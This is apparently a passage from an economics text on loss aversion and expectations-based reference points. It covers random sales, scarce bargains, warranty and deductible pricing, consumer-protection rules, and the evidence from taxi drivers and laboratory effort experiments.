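If the buyer is also loss-averse about money, the lowest price has to fall to $50, as in the earlier example, and hoping for a bargain makes her less willing to pay high prices. Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that the seller still earns more from random prices than from any fixed price, however weak the buyer's loss aversion is.

The most profitable prices come in two parts. With the same values of η and λ, sale prices run from $50 to about $81, with density

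(1 + ηλ)/[η(λ − 1)(v + p)].

Here the density is 2/(100 + p), so the chance that the price is in any one-dollar band is about 1.3 percent near $50 and 1.1 percent near $81. The total chance of a sale price between $50 and $81 is 2 × ln(181/150), or about 38 percent. The rest of the time, the shop charges a single regular price, about $147 in Heidhues and Kőszegi's illustration. Sale prices average about $65, so the average of all prices is about $116.

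Sale prices make it impossible for her to plan never to buy. The regular price is too high to do that, and she could credibly refuse it. She pays it because of how her plans compare:

| Plan | Chance of getting the shoes | Value to her beforehand | Would she follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0% | $0 | No, she would buy at $50 |
| Buy only in a sale | 38% | −$66 | Yes |
| Buy at every price | 100% | −$56 | Yes |

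The values include the buyer's expected pain of going without the shoes or of paying more than she might have. If she plans to buy only in a sale, she can't be sure of getting the shoes, and she dislikes that uncertainty so much that she would rather buy at the regular price as well.

Since she strictly prefers to buy at every price, the shop could charge a little more. If s is the chance of a sale and m is the average sale price, the condition in Heidhues and Kőszegi's proof allows a regular price of up to

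v + 2η(λ − 1)sm/[1 + η(λ − 1)s].

This comes to about $156, higher than the $147 in their illustration, and raises the average price to $122. At either figure, she pays more than the shoes are worth to her and would be better off if she could commit to never buying.

A shop that used only one sale price would earn the most by charging $50 about one time in five and $129 otherwise, for an average of $113. It earns more with a range of sale prices because it rarely has to charge as little as $50. Once the buyer has some chance of buying, she can't refuse a slightly higher sale price either. The regular price should stay fixed. If it varied, she would mind the high prices more than she enjoyed the low ones, and would be less willing to pay it.

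The shop may lose money on each discounted pair and still gain overall. It can even profit from shoes that cost $110 to supply but are worth only $100 to the customer, even though producing them wastes resources. A law against selling below cost would stop the shop from charging $50 for those shoes, and without below-cost sales it could not get her to buy them.

### What the shop has to be able to do

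The shop needs a way to commit to holding sales. Once customers expect to buy, it would earn more by charging everyone the regular price, but customers who expected this would plan to stay away. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that a patient shop could build a reputation for holding sales. Customers would need to know roughly how often and how far prices fall, which is more plausible for groceries than for rugs.

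The shop must also know what the product is worth to the customer. Someone who values the shoes at $200 benefits from prices between $50 and $147. When customers value the product differently, the harm falls on those who sometimes buy it but value it least. Even their loss depends on what they would otherwise do with the money, since another shop might exploit them instead.

The result also depends on customers counting gains and losses in goods separately from those in money. If the customer looked only at the value of the shoes minus their price, she would pay at most $100 whatever she expected. Heidhues and Kőszegi defend the assumption by pointing to the endowment effect, which people would not show if they looked only at the whole transaction. But loss aversion probably explains only part of that effect, which weakens this defense.

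Finally, the customer has to be able to find out the price easily. If checking it takes a little effort, the shop can tempt her to look by sometimes giving the product away. If checking costs her more than $50, even the chance of free shoes wouldn't make her go, so she can plan to stay at home and the shop does best with a fixed price. Supermarkets meet the condition of easy checking, because people see the price of biscuits while shopping for other things.

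### Supermarket sales and other explanations

Supermarket prices follow a similar pattern. They change every two or three weeks on average, usually by dropping below the regular price and then quickly returning to it. The regular price changes about once a year. During sales that last several weeks, the sale price changes in 49 percent of weeks for the median product category, whereas the regular price changes in only 6 percent of weeks.

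Sale prices make up about 30 percent of price observations in supermarkets, close to the 38 percent in the example. But temporary price changes lower the price by 22 percent on average, while the average sale price in the example is more than 50 percent below the regular price. Weaker loss aversion brings both figures closer to the supermarket data. If λ is 1.5, so that losses weigh 1.25 times as much as gains overall, the same formulas give sales about 30 percent of the time and an average discount of about 30 percent. The customer still pays about 11 percent more than the product is worth to her.

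Other theories explain sales without loss aversion. In a 1984 model by John Conlisk and colleagues, people who will pay a lot for a durable product buy it at once, while others wait. When enough people are waiting, the seller briefly cuts the price to sell to them. In other models, each shop has some loyal customers and competes for the rest, so it switches unpredictably between a high price that its loyal customers will pay and a low one that attracts the others.

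Comparing profits at regular and sale prices could help to tell these theories apart. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, the shop earns more at the regular price than during a sale, and holds sales only to influence what customers expect. A shop that cuts its price for people who have been waiting needs higher profits during the sale, because it loses some later purchases. If shops switch prices to compete for disloyal customers, high and low prices should be equally profitable. Heidhues and Kőszegi knew of no systematic comparison of these profits.

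The indirect evidence is mixed. Margaret Slade found that low past prices for crackers in a small American town raised current purchases, which fits attachment but also habit and brand loyalty. Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester found that mail-order customers ordered less after seeing a heavy discount on an item they had recently bought at a high price. For some goods, people buy much more during sales than at other times, which suggests that they stock up, whereas the customer in the basic model buys one unit at every price. Loss aversion may contribute to supermarket sales, but customers who stock up or wait for low prices probably explain a large part of them.

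### Bargains in limited supply

A shop can create the same uncertainty with two fixed prices if one of the products is likely to sell out. Rosato (2016), in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers*, shows how a bargain in limited supply can help sell a more expensive substitute.

In a dollar version of Rosato's example, again with η at 1 and λ at 3, every customer values a large television at $600 and a small one at $400. The large one costs the shop $360 and the small one $200. If the shop had to keep enough stock for everyone, it would sell only the large television, at $600, and earn $240 per customer.

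Instead, it advertises the large television at $300 but stocks enough for only a quarter of its customers, and sells the small one at $600. At $300, even a customer who had planned to buy nothing would take the large television if she found it in stock, so she can't credibly plan to buy nothing. If it has sold out, she can pay $600 for a small television worth $400 to her or go home without one. Because she expected to own a television, going home is equivalent to losing $825 and buying the small one is equivalent to losing $575, so she buys the small one.

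The shop loses $60 on each large television and makes $400 on each small one, for an average profit of $285 per customer. On average, a customer pays $525 for a television worth $450 to her, before counting any disappointment. As with random sales, she would be better off if she could commit to never buying.

A shop can profit from selling the better product at a loss because shoppers who miss out on it buy a substitute instead. The more they wanted the bargain, the more they will pay for the substitute to avoid leaving empty-handed. This differs from the usual reason for selling an item at a loss, which is the hope that people will buy other things along with it. Stocking more of the bargain strengthens shoppers' attachment to it but leaves fewer of them to buy the expensive substitute, so the shop always stocks less of the bargain than of the substitute.

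The method fails when the products differ too much, because customers dislike not knowing which one they will get. It works best with near-identical products, which a shop can create itself, for example by putting the same television in two frames. If some customers value the product more than others, the bargain can bring in people who would not have bought at the ordinary price, so its overall effect on welfare is unclear.

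Shops often run out of promoted goods. A study of American retailers found that advertised items were out of stock twice as often as comparable unadvertised items. Across several studies, between 30 and 80 percent of customers who couldn't find a product were willing to buy a substitute in the same shop. They were more willing if the missing product had been on sale or if the shop had announced limited supplies, and more likely to leave with nothing if the shortage surprised them.

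These results fit Rosato's explanation, but someone who needs a television may buy another one without feeling any attachment. Announcing limited supplies could also make customers less angry with the shop. A retailer could test the theory by fixing the substitute's price and varying only the advertised chance of getting the bargain. If attachment matters, a larger share of the people who miss the bargain should buy the substitute when that chance is higher.

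American rules allow bargains of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission's guides on bait advertising require shops to stock enough of an advertised product to meet the demand they can reasonably expect, unless the advertisement clearly states that supplies are limited. Rosato argues that this exception may hurt customers. Without a credible promise about stock, a shop would be tempted to say that the bargain had sold out, and customers who expected this would not come. The disclosure makes the promise credible, which allows the bargain to attract customers. Rosato suggests requiring shops to issue rainchecks, which let customers buy an out-of-stock product later at the advertised price. German rules defined adequate stock as enough to cover two days of normal demand.

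### Advertising that creates attachment

A shop can create uncertainty through truthful advertising as well as through prices and stock levels. In *Creating Attachment through Advertising*, Karle and Schumacher find that a monopolist does best to reveal only some of a product's features.

Suppose a rug is worth $240 to the 40 percent of customers whose rooms it suits and $80 to everyone else. If the advertisement shows the pattern, customers know in advance which group they are in. The best fixed price is then $240, which earns the shop $96 per customer before costs.

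Now suppose the advertisement gives only the size and a price of $120, and customers first see the pattern in the shop. With η at 1 and λ at 3, a customer who had planned not to buy would still buy if the rug suited her room, because $120 is half of what it would then be worth to her. She therefore can't credibly plan to go without it. She could plan to buy only if it suits her room, but she would have a 60 percent chance of missing something she had looked forward to. She prefers to plan on buying it either way, and the shop earns $120 per customer.

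Six in ten customers now pay $120 for a rug worth $80 to them. The average rug is worth $144 to its buyer, so customers appear to gain $24 on average. But the risk of disappointment costs them the equivalent of about $77, which leaves them about $53 worse off than if they could have ruled out buying.

The example assumes that customers can't find the pattern elsewhere before they form expectations. Photographs from earlier buyers would protect customers as well as a fuller advertisement would, if customers saw the photographs early enough. A customer who first sees the pattern in the shop has all the information she needs, but by then she already expects to own the rug.

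### Why prices often stay the same

Many firms, such as cinemas and restaurants, often keep the same prices for long periods rather than holding random sales. *Competition and Price Variation when Consumers Are Loss Averse* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2008) uses loss aversion to explain both this and why competitors often charge the same price for different products.

Suppose customers expect every firm to charge $14. If one firm charges more, its customers must either pay more or switch to a product that suits them less, and both feel like losses. If it charges less, its competitors' customers must accept a product that suits them less in order to save money. They feel the worse product as a loss and the saving only as a gain, so if λ is 3, a small price cut attracts only half as many customers as an equal increase drives away. Firms therefore often do best to leave the price alone, even when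 their costs change.

All firms can charge the same price whatever their costs if the difference between the highest and lowest possible cost is no more than

(λ − 1)/2 × t/n,

where t measures how much customers mind getting a product that is not quite what they want and n is the number of firms. Without loss aversion, firms with equal costs would add t/n to their costs to set the price. If t/n is $2, λ is 3 and costs vary between $10 and $11, every firm can charge the same price, which can be anything from $13 to $14. Without loss aversion, no firm would charge more than $13.

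In this model, loss aversion makes prices steadier but not lower. The firms could all end up charging any one of several prices, so they would gain if customers came to expect a higher one. Steady and equal prices are not proof of collusion, because they arise here even though each firm chooses its price independently.

Spiegler (2011), in *Monopoly Pricing when Consumers are Antagonized by Unexpected Price Increases*, finds that loss aversion lowers the average price when it applies only to prices. In this model, each customer remembers one of the firm's past prices and becomes less willing to buy if the current price is higher.

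Suppose a firm's costs are equally likely to be $20 or $60, and what customers will pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. If customers are not loss-averse, the firm charges $60 when costs are low and $80 when they are high. If each dollar above the price a customer remembers lowers what they will pay by another dollar, the best prices are about $63 and $74, and the average price falls from $70 to about $69. The firm cuts its high price because customers resent it, and raises its low price so that fewer customers remember a bargain.

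Spiegler knew of only one attempt to test in the field whether unexpected price increases antagonise customers, and it did not support the idea. Firms also have other reasons to keep prices steady, such as the cost of changing them.

Flat-rate tariffs remove a similar surprise, and Fabian Herweg and Konrad Mierendorff argued in 2013 that loss aversion can explain why such tariffs are common.

The models give different results mainly because they treat attachment differently. Spiegler leaves it out. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's 2008 model, every customer buys one of the products, so a firm can't profit by making customers expect to buy something they could have gone without. Random sales work by creating that expectation in customers who could otherwise choose not to buy.

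Loss aversion can also make competitors' prices differ more. *Competition under Consumer Loss Aversion* (Karle and Peitz, 2012) studies markets where some customers know their tastes from the start and others learn them later. In an earlier paper, Karle and Peitz found that loss aversion can widen the price difference between two unequal firms if customers see the prices before they know which product suits them. Jidong Zhou reached a similar conclusion for customers who compare every price with the most prominent one. The prominent firm gains more by being cheaper than its competitor than it loses by being more expensive, so it varies its price at random.

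### When competition protects the customer

Competition protects loss-averse customers best if it takes place before they form their plans. Heidhues and Kőszegi consider two shops with equal costs that announce their prices, or the chances of each price, before a customer decides which shop to visit. She avoids a shop whose random sales would leave her worse off. Each shop therefore charges a fixed price equal to its cost and no longer profits from her loss aversion.

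A loss-averse buyer still overpays for a shop's product, but by much less, if she can buy a competing product at the last minute. Suppose the shop sells shoes worth $100 to her, and a plainer pair worth $60 is always available elsewhere for $30. She will always buy at least the plain pair, so the shop can use random sales only to charge for the extra $40 of value. Its sale prices run from $50 to about $62, and its regular price is about $90, compared with about $150 without the competing product.

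The higher common prices in Heidhues and Kőszegi's 2008 model arise because firms set prices after customers have formed their expectations, so a price cut comes too late to change those expectations. *Selling in Advance to Loss Averse Consumers* considers tickets and new products that people can buy before they know whether they will want them. In these markets, loss aversion weakens competition over prices but strengthens competition over discounts for buying early.

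Black Friday is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition eliminates exploitation. Rosato's model has a single seller, but on Black Friday many competing retailers advertise scarce bargains at the same time. Customers may find it too much trouble to compare their chances of getting a bargain at each shop, or they may overestimate those chances. Rosato shows that if customers are sure they will get the advertised product, the shop can charge the product's full value and still use it to sell the substitute.

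Competition can leave customers who misjudge their own behaviour worse off. Balzer and Young (2026), in *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation*, model people who make an effort to understand their mistakes if those mistakes are costly enough. In one example, a naive borrower takes a loan with low minimum repayments, expecting to repay it early, but later makes only the minimum payments and so pays more interest than expected. A monopolist limits how much it exploits such borrowers, because heavier exploitation would give more of them a reason to become careful. Competing lenders have to offer whatever looks most attractive to a naive borrower, and may exploit each one more as a result. Competition also passes some of the lenders' profits on to borrowers, but the extra effort of avoiding mistakes can outweigh that gain.

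The loss-averse customers in the models of random sales have no such mistake to discover, since they already predict their own behaviour correctly.

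## Low deductibles and extended warranties, from 2007

A shop that varies its prices at random profits from customers' dislike of uncertainty. An insurer can profit from the same dislike without creating the uncertainty, because roofs leak and washing machines break down. In 2007 Kőszegi and Rabin applied their model to insurance and suggested that it could explain why people pay so much for low deductibles and extended warranties.

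A deductible is the part of an insured loss that the customer pays. Kiplinger's *What Is the 1% Deductible Rule in Home Insurance?* gives the example of a hurricane that does $5,000 of damage to a roof. With a $500 deductible, the customer pays $500 and the insurer pays $4,500. Raising the deductible from $500 to $1,000 can lower the premium, the price of the policy, by as much as 25 percent.

### What homeowners paid for a lower deductible

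In 2010 the economist Justin Sydnor analysed 49,992 policies from a large American home insurer. Customers could choose a deductible of $1,000, $500, $250 or $100, and 83 percent had one of the two middle options. Schilbach (2020) reproduces the main results in *Psychology and Economics*.

Customers with a $500 deductible paid an average of $99.85 a year more than they would have for a $1,000 one. They made 4.3 claims a year for every 100 policies, so Bushong (2025), in *Behavioral Economics*, calculates that the extra $500 of cover was worth about $21.50 a year. At that rate, a household would make a claim about once every 23 years, and would pay roughly $2,300 in extra premiums to save $500 once. Customers with a $250 deductible paid a further $74 a year for another $250 of cover, which was worth about $12 a year.

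In standard theory, people buy insurance because a dollar matters more to them when they are poorer. For this to justify the $500 deductible, a household would have to value a dollar more than five times as much after a claim as in a year without one, even though the claim leaves it at most $1,000 poorer.

Economists measure this attitude with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who doesn't mind risk. Choices about large sums usually imply a coefficient below 2. At 2, a person would accept as little as $66,667 for certain instead of an even chance of ending up with $50,000 or $100,000. At 30, she would accept as little as $51,209, barely more than the worse outcome. A typical new customer who chose the $500 deductible would need a coefficient above 1,800 if she had $1 million, and Bushong puts it above 20 even for someone with only $10,000. Nearly all the low-deductible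 customers would have to be so cautious that they would refuse a coin flip that could lose them $1,000, however much they could win.

Some of them had not reconsidered an old choice. When the lower deductible cost $50 a year, at least 90 percent of both new and long-standing customers had it. At $100, the share fell to 67 percent among people who had been customers for less than three years, but hardly changed among those who had been customers for more than ten. Inertia can't explain why two-thirds of the newer customers still paid for the lower deductible.

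### Expected premiums and unexpected bills

Loss aversion doesn't explain why people choose low deductibles and extended warranties if they measure losses from the status quo, because the premium and the repair bill are then both losses. Diminishing sensitivity to losses would even make them inclined to skip the coverage and gamble on having no repair bill.

Kőszegi and Rabin get a different answer by using expectations as the reference point. They consider someone who can pay $55 to insure against a 50% chance of losing $100. If she had expected to pay nothing, she turns the insurance down. If she had planned to pay the $55, she doesn't feel it as a loss. Going without insurance would then give her an even chance of ending up $45 worse off or $55 better off than she expected, and since losses count about twice as much as gains, she buys the insurance.

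Most buyers of insurance commit themselves well in advance. If q is the chance of a claim, the most such a buyer will pay to lower the deductible by D is

qD + η(λ − 1)q(1 − q)D.

The first part is the expected saving and the second is the disappointment she expects to avoid. With η at 1 and λ at 3, Sydnor's $500 customers would value the saving at $21.50 and avoiding the disappointment at about $41. They would pay up to $63, nearly three times the expected saving but well short of the $100 they were charged. For them to pay $100, λ would have to be about 4.8, which makes losses weigh almost three times as much as gains overall.

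Other risks weaken the effect. In another of Kőszegi and Rabin's examples, a person facing an even chance of winning or losing $100 would pay $48 to avoid it if she faced no other risk. If she also faced an unavoidable risk of gaining or losing up to $100, she would pay less than $9, and if that other risk were up to $1,000, she would pay 56 cents. Most households face larger uncertainties than a $500 repair, so the explanation works only if they think about each policy separately.

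### Overweighting small risks

People may also treat small risks as if they were larger. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, tested this with 4,170 households that had recently bought car and home insurance from one American company. They used only each household's first choice of deductible, to avoid counting people who had renewed without thinking. They predicted each household's chance of a claim from more than a million yearly records, then estimated how heavily households must have weighted that chance.

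| Actual chance of a claim | Weight that fits the choices | Weight from loss aversion alone (η = 1, λ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6% |
| 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 10% | 16% | 28% |

When the risk rises from 2 to 10 percent, the weight that fits the choices only doubles, but under loss aversion it would more than quadruple. A higher λ would fit the first row better and the last row worse. Barseghyan and colleagues therefore reject loss aversion as the sole explanation, though it could contribute alongside the overweighting.

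They could separate overweighting from the standard explanation because households had more than two deductibles to choose from. Suppose a household with a 5 percent chance of a claim will pay $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500. If it overweights the risk, it will pay half as much, $25, to cut the deductible from $500 to $250. If it is cautious because a dollar matters more when it is poorer, it will pay only $18.61, since the remaining loss is smaller.

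Their data can't show whether a household knows its risk is 5 percent but gives it too much weight, or believes the risk is 11 percent. Only the second kind of household would benefit from learning the true figure. Sydnor doubted that mistaken beliefs explained the home-insurance choices, because many customers had been with the company for over 15 years. To justify paying $100, they would have had to expect a claim about every five years. About half of households with a 4.3 percent claim rate go 15 years without a claim, which should have surprised anyone who expected one that often.

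Experimenters can tell people the odds, which removes doubt about what odds they believe they face. *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor, 2019) measured loss aversion, probability weighting and other attitudes in 1,730 people, then used 17 models to predict the same people's insurance choices from these measurements. The predictions were poor, often worse than random guesses. Barseghyan and colleagues also needed a lot of random error to fit their data. In simulations, this error changed a household's deductible about half the time, though usually by only one step.

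### Health plans that cost more whatever happens

Some people choose a low deductible that can't save them money. If an employee pays $600 more in premiums to lower her deductible by $500, she is $600 worse off in a healthy year and $100 worse off in a bad one. Economists say the high-deductible plan dominates hers.

In 2017 Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor reported on 23,894 employees of an American firm choosing from a large menu of health insurance plans that differed only in premiums and cost-sharing. Most chose dominated plans and spent an extra amount equal to 24 percent of their premiums as a result. Low-income employees were more likely to choose dominated plans.

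Neither overweighting the risk nor standard risk aversion can justify such a choice, and loss aversion barely can. With η at 1 and λ at 3, an employee with a 75 percent chance of owing a $500 deductible would pay up to $562 to remove it, because she dislikes not knowing whether she will owe it. But follow-up experiments by Bhargava and colleagues pointed to poor understanding of insurance more than to an informed dislike of deductibles or to the size of the menu.

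Firms often offer menus of this kind. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor examined American firms that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimated that the high-deductible plan dominated the other at roughly half of these firms.

### Extended warranties at the till

Extended warranties cover repairs after the manufacturer's guarantee runs out. In 2004 BusinessWeek reported that the American electronics chains Best Buy and Circuit City made profit margins of 50 to 60 percent on them, far more than on the products.

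Suppose a washing machine has a 10 percent chance of needing a $300 repair, so a warranty costs the shop $30 on average. With η at 1 and λ at 3, the most a customer will pay for the warranty depends on when she thinks about it.

| Customer's situation | Most she will pay |
|---|---|
| She hears of the warranty at the till and hadn't planned to buy one | $30 |
| She had planned to buy it, but can still change her mind at the till | $55 |
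| She commits herself well in advance | $84 |

In the first case, the price of the warranty is an unexpected loss, just as the repair would be, so loss aversion doesn't increase what the buyer will pay. Expensive warranties should therefore be hard to sell as a surprise, yet shops have long sold them at the till.

Exaggerated fears of breakdown could explain it. If the customer thinks the machine has a 30 percent chance of failing, she will pay $90 without any planning. José Miguel Abito and Yuval Salant combined an electronics retailer's sales data with experiments and concluded that buyers' overestimates of failure rates were an important source of warranty profits. Pranav Jindal used a survey that stated the failure rates and repair costs of washing machines, and found instead that loss aversion was the main reason people wanted a warranty. Because the survey gave people the failure rates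 and time to consider the warranty, it may underestimate how much mistaken estimates contribute in a shop.

Selling at the till also helps the seller because the customer is thinking about something else. *Insurance*, a chapter on consumers' financial decisions, describes Australian consumer credit insurance, which covers loan repayments if the borrower dies or loses their income. Borrowers were concentrating on getting the loan and had little chance to compare policies. Many could never have claimed, for instance because they didn't work enough days or had an illness the policy excluded. In 2019 the Australian regulator found that insurers had paid out only about 19 cents in claims for each dollar of premiums, and 11 cents for policies sold with credit cards.

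Sydnor's homeowners got a similar return on their lower deductible, about 22 cents per dollar. They chose from a clear list of prices and could certainly make a claim, so a low payout alone doesn't show that a seller misled anyone.

### Rules on add-on insurance

Britain's Competition Commission investigated warranties on electrical goods and concluded in 2003 that shops faced too little competition once a customer had chosen a product. Since 2005, shops have had to display the warranty's price next to the product's, keep a quotation open for 30 days and give a full refund to anyone who cancels within 45 days. In 2012 the Office of Fair Trading still thought that selling at the till gave retailers an advantage. Three large chains agreed to set up a comparison website.

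Showing the price early could even increase demand. In the washing-machine example, a customer who sees the price in time to plan will pay up to $55 instead of $30. She benefits if she uses that time to find a cheaper warranty, but if she doesn't, the shop can charge her more.

Some regulators interrupt the sale with a waiting period. Since 2015, British car dealers have had to wait at least two days before completing a sale of guaranteed asset protection insurance, unless the customer comes back sooner and asks for it. This insurance tops up the payout if a car is written off. The Financial Conduct Authority later estimated that the rule had reduced dealers' sales of it by 16 to 23 percent. The rule did much less to improve value for money. In 2024 the regulator reported that insurers were paying out only 6 percent of premiums in claims and that some passed 70 percent on as commission. Several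 firms agreed to stop selling the product until they had improved it. Australia introduced a four-day wait for most add-on insurance in 2021, after most large lenders had stopped selling consumer credit insurance.

Since 2014, European Union law has entitled customers to a refund if they paid for an extra because they didn't untick a preselected box.

### When expensive cover is exploitation

Suppose the shop charges $80 for the washing-machine warranty. A customer who commits in advance and knows the failure rate would rather pay that than face a risk she finds as bad as losing $84. The shop makes $50, and she gets the certainty she wanted. She might have got it for less elsewhere, but the shop has not made her want something she would otherwise have refused.

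Another customer buys the same warranty on the spot because she thinks the machine has a 30 percent chance of failing. She would have paid at most $30 if she had known the true rate. A shop that encourages her mistake exploits her, but mainly through her false belief and only partly through her reference point. A borrower who pays for cover they can never claim on loses the whole premium.

It is harder to judge a sales assistant who truthfully describes an expensive breakdown to a customer who had never worried about one. The warranty relieves her worry if it lasts, but if it would have faded by the time she got home, the assistant created the problem that the warranty solves. One way to find out is to ask her a few days later whether she still wants the warranty, with the failure rate and a competitor's price in front of her. A waiting period does part of this. Most buyers of the car insurance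 still went ahead after one, though few of them can have known how little of their premium would go towards paying claims.

A household that could not afford a $300 repair has a good reason to pay more than $30 for cover, even if it is not loss averse. A household that can afford the repair would usually do better to put the price of each warranty into a repair fund. Paying a bill from that fund should also feel less like a loss.

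## Tests of the expectations theory and the management of workers' earnings expectations, from 1997

Shops, insurers and employers can profit by managing expectations only if people measure gains and losses against what they expect. Taxi drivers offer a natural test, because many choose their own hours. If a driver expects to make $240 in a shift and counts anything less as a loss, she should be keen to reach $240 and less keen to keep driving afterwards.

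In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that New York cab drivers worked shorter hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers aimed for a daily income and went home once they had it. Drivers who do this earn less than they could for the same total hours. A driver who makes $30 an hour one day and $20 the next, and stops at $240 on both, works 20 hours for $480. Working ten hours each day would bring in $500.

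### When a driver stops at her target

Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, sets out when an earnings target should matter to a driver. In the model, a dollar is worth more to her below the target than above it, and each further hour of driving is harder than the last. She stops before reaching the target if fares are very poor and continues past it if they are very good. When fares are in between, she stops exactly at the target, because driving longer is worth the effort only while she is below it.

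Suppose a driver expects to earn $30 an hour and drive for eight hours, so her target is $240. A dollar counts twice as much to her below the target as above it. Without a target, she would work 10 percent longer if her hourly earnings were 10 percent higher.

| Actual hourly earnings | Hours with a $240 target | Hours without a target |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| $26 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| $30 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
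| $36 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| $45 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

The driver stops at her target if she turns out to earn between about $26 and $37 an hour, and within that range better fares shorten her day. But if she had expected $45 an hour, her target would have been higher and she would have worked 12 hours. If targets come from expectations, good pay can make drivers work less only when it is unexpected.

### The dispute over taxi drivers

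Farber had long doubted the 1997 finding. Camerer and colleagues calculated hourly earnings by dividing income by hours, so errors in the recorded hours could make it falsely appear that drivers worked longer when hourly pay was lower. If a driver makes $200 in eight hours but the record shows ten, the day looks both longer and worse paid than it was. The researchers tried to correct for this with other drivers' earnings on the same day, but anything that affects all drivers at once, such as the weather, could still distort the result.

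In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), Farber argued that one good day hardly changes a driver's wealth, so when she stops should depend far more on the hours she has worked than on the money she has made. New data from 21 drivers supported this. *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008) allowed for an income target, but Farber estimated that a driver's target varied widely from day to day and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

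Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, used Farber's data to defend the expectations theory. They assumed that each driver has targets for both hours and income, equal to the driver's past averages for that day of the week. Suppose a driver would ordinarily want $20 for another hour of work. If losses weigh twice as much as gains overall, she will accept $10 an hour before she reaches either target, but will want $20 between the two and $40 after both. If she can earn $25 an hour, she works until she has reached both targets and then stops.

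On a good day a driver reaches her income target before her hours target, so her hours should decide when she stops, while on a bad day the order is reversed and her income should decide. A classical driver, who has no targets, would have no reason to switch. Crawford and Meng found that when a driver's first hour had gone better than expected, hours worked had a significant effect on stopping and income did not. When it had gone worse, the reverse was true.

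Taxis later began to record every trip electronically, which gave Farber the complete records for 2009 to 2013. He analysed about five million shifts by 8,802 randomly chosen drivers. They tended to work longer when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have predicted the increase. Time of day, season and fare rises predicted about seven-eighths of the variation in average hourly earnings, so surprises could not matter much. New drivers who responded less to earnings were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed learned to work more when earnings were higher.

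Income targets had also become a popular explanation for the shortage of taxis in the rain. Farber found that drivers earned no more per hour when it rained. They had passengers for 4.8 percent more of the time, but traffic was slower and they drove passengers 2.4 percent fewer miles. About 7 percent fewer taxis were on the road, probably because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

Some signs of targeting remained. In the version published in 2015, Farber found that a driver's chance of ending a shift depended strongly on hours worked and at best weakly on income. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, suspected that the effect of income looked weak because drivers adjust their targets during the day. In records of more than five million shifts from 2013, they found that for a driver who had worked eight and a half hours, an extra 10 percent of the day's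 earnings raised the chance of stopping by 3 percent. If the extra money came in the most recent hour, it raised the chance by 10 percent, while extra money from the first four hours had little or no effect. They estimated that a driver's reference point adjusts to about 40 percent of an unexpected change in earnings within an hour and 90 percent within four.

Tiredness could produce a similar pattern. If tired drivers go home after a poor hour but some carry on a little longer after a good one, the drivers still working after a good hour will be more tired on average, and so more likely to stop soon, than those still working after a poor one. Recent earnings would then predict stopping even if nobody had a target.

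Experiments with real workers avoid this problem, and they provide little evidence for targets. In *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025) had a foreign customer pay Indian market vendors 500 rupees for a pack of betel nuts that normally sold for 17. The overpayment was about a week's earnings, but the vendors did not go home earlier or haggle less. They may have adjusted to the windfall by the afternoon, or not counted it toward the day's earnings. Targets also need not come from expectations. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, report that many Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers aim for the cash they need that day, perhaps as a rule to keep themselves working at a tiring job.

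### Effort in the laboratory

Researchers can control expectations better in a laboratory than in the field. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009) offered students in Bonn 20 cents for each table in which they correctly counted the zeros. The students could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student chose one of two sealed envelopes, which stayed closed until the student stopped working. One contained a card awarding the student's accumulated earnings, and the other contained a card awarding a fixed payment.

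The fixed payment was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60. To a classical agent, one more table is worth 10 cents on average in both groups, because she has an even chance of being paid for it. A loss-averse agent also cares about the gap between the two possible payments, since a wide gap means a larger disappointment. Another table narrows the gap while her earnings are below the fixed payment and widens it once they are above. With a piece rate of w, one more table is worth

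w/2 + (w/4)η(λ − 1) below the fixed payment, and

w/2 − (w/4)η(λ − 1) above it.

With η at 1 and λ at 2, counting another table is worth 15 cents to the worker while her earnings are below the fixed payment and 5 cents once they are above it. If the effort of counting another table feels like losing 8 cents, she stops when her earnings equal the fixed payment.

Many students did stop at exactly that point. Those with the €7 payment also worked longer and accumulated about €2 more. Abeler and colleagues checked whether students had stopped there only because they kept seeing the number. A third group saw "3 euros" just as often, but as a possible bonus on top of their earnings, and did not tend to stop at €3.

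Later tests were less favourable. Camerer and others repeated the experiment in 2016 with a much larger sample and reproduced the result only weakly. In 2017, Uri Gneezy, Lorenz Goette, Charles Sprenger and Florian Zimmermann varied workers' expectations more widely and found that effort did not rise and fall with those expectations as the theory predicts.

### Mugs, pens and differences between people

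Abeler and colleagues changed what workers could receive along with what they expected, but experiments on exchange can vary expectations while keeping the final choice the same. In 2011 Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster gave people a mug and told them they had either a 10 or a 90 percent chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen. People who had expected to keep the mug were more likely to keep it when they got the choice. In a second experiment, people with a high chance of receiving an item for free valued it 20 to 30 percent more than people with a low chance.

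However, someone who owns a mug and expects to keep it may prefer it for reasons other than that expectation. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Ori Heffetz and John List removed ownership by treating a mug and a pen identically except for the chance of getting each. Expectations alone produced none of the endowment effect. In *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, Smith (2018) also used a lottery to vary people's expectations and found no effect on what they would pay.

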